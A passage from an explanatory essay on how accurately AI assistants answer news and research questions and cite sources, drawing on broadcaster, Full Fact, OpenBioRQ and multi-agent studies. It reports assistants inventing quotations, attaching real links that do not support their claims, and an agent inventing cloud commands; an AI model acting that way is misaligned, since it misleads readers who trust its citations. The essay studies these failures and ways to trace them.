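The test may overstate how often sourcing fails in ordinary use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters were also judging how assistants treated the broadcasters' own journalism, while campaigning for more control over its use. But many of the errors they describe are easy to verify. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the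 same answer.

In an error like the invented bridge sentence, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the assistant had probably turned the outlets' wording into a quotation.

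The assistants also rarely declined to answer. Including extra questions from individual broadcasters, they refused only 17 of 3,113.

In the BBC's share of the answers, the proportion with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly, but it doesn't appear to have published another round. It was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

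More recently, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered about one question in 16 wrong (93.7% correct), and GPT-5 about one in 7 (85.0% correct). In an August test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

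The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the whole country.

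These figures can't be used to test the 20% bound because they come from finished chatbots, most of which can search the web, but the bound applies to base models answering from memory.

### Real links that don't support the claim

When a link is cited for a claim, the page may not exist, may contain nothing about the claim, or may support only part of it. Software can easily check whether the page exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

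*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured the difference by asking three AI models about unsolved problems in biomedicine. The models gave 4,649 citations to real publications:

- 37.4% supported the claim.
- 46.7% supported part of it.
- 15.9% didn't support it, or about 740 citations.

AI models graded the answers, and the last figure was 10.6% when a second model graded them. The questions were unusually hard, so the rates for everyday questions may be lower. Even so, all 4,649 would have passed a check only for whether each publication existed.

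Older tests also found many unsupported claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it gave. An earlier evaluation cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported.

A model trained on fully recorded data can still give false answers, partly because it can produce a statement and its citation separately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study by van Dort and Heuss of the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. For example, the model might write a date from memory and then link to a page on the same subject.

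The number of links is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. In the comparison of six models on news questions, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini was right more often. The correlation between citing and accuracy across the models was weak and not statistically significant, though a test of only six models could easily miss a real relationship.

A wrong citation doesn't prove the claim is false, either. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a research system in which several AI agents pass information to one another. In one report, an agent gave figures from other documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't contain them. A reader who checked the link might have rejected figures that did have a source. In another case, an agent invented instructions for Google's cloud software, including commands that don't appear in the documentation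 it cited.

### What readers and developers can do with a trace

A link is still much better than no link, because it gives readers a place to start checking. They can open the source for the Trudeau quotation and look for the exact words, without having to search for the statement first.

This works only if readers open the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do. *Verified Misguidance* cites research showing that people find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it. An assistant could quote the sentence it relies on next to each link, so readers can compare it with the claim without leaving the answer. Software would then have to check that the quoted sentence appears in the source, since assistants also alter quotations.

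Developers can use a trace to find where an error began. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a search tool made up a claim about the US Space Force. The claim passed through three agents and reached the reader with links to real articles that didn't contain it. The researchers traced it back to the search tool by comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. Someone who saw only the final report might have blamed the agent that wrote it.

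Tracing an answer back to training data works best for distinctive mistakes. If OLMo produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", a word-for-word search of its data would quickly find any papers that contain it, but wouldn't prove that those papers caused the error. *TRAK* (2023) defines the harder task of "fact tracing" as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the error disappears. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to use methods that estimate each document's influence on trillions of tokens of data. A word-for-word search can at least narrow billions of documents to a few worth testing.

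Sometimes the search finds no false document to remove. A developer who traced the false sentence about Mill Bridge would find two accurate documents, and deleting either one would remove a true fact from the corpus. It would be better to have the model look up the bridge before giving a date.
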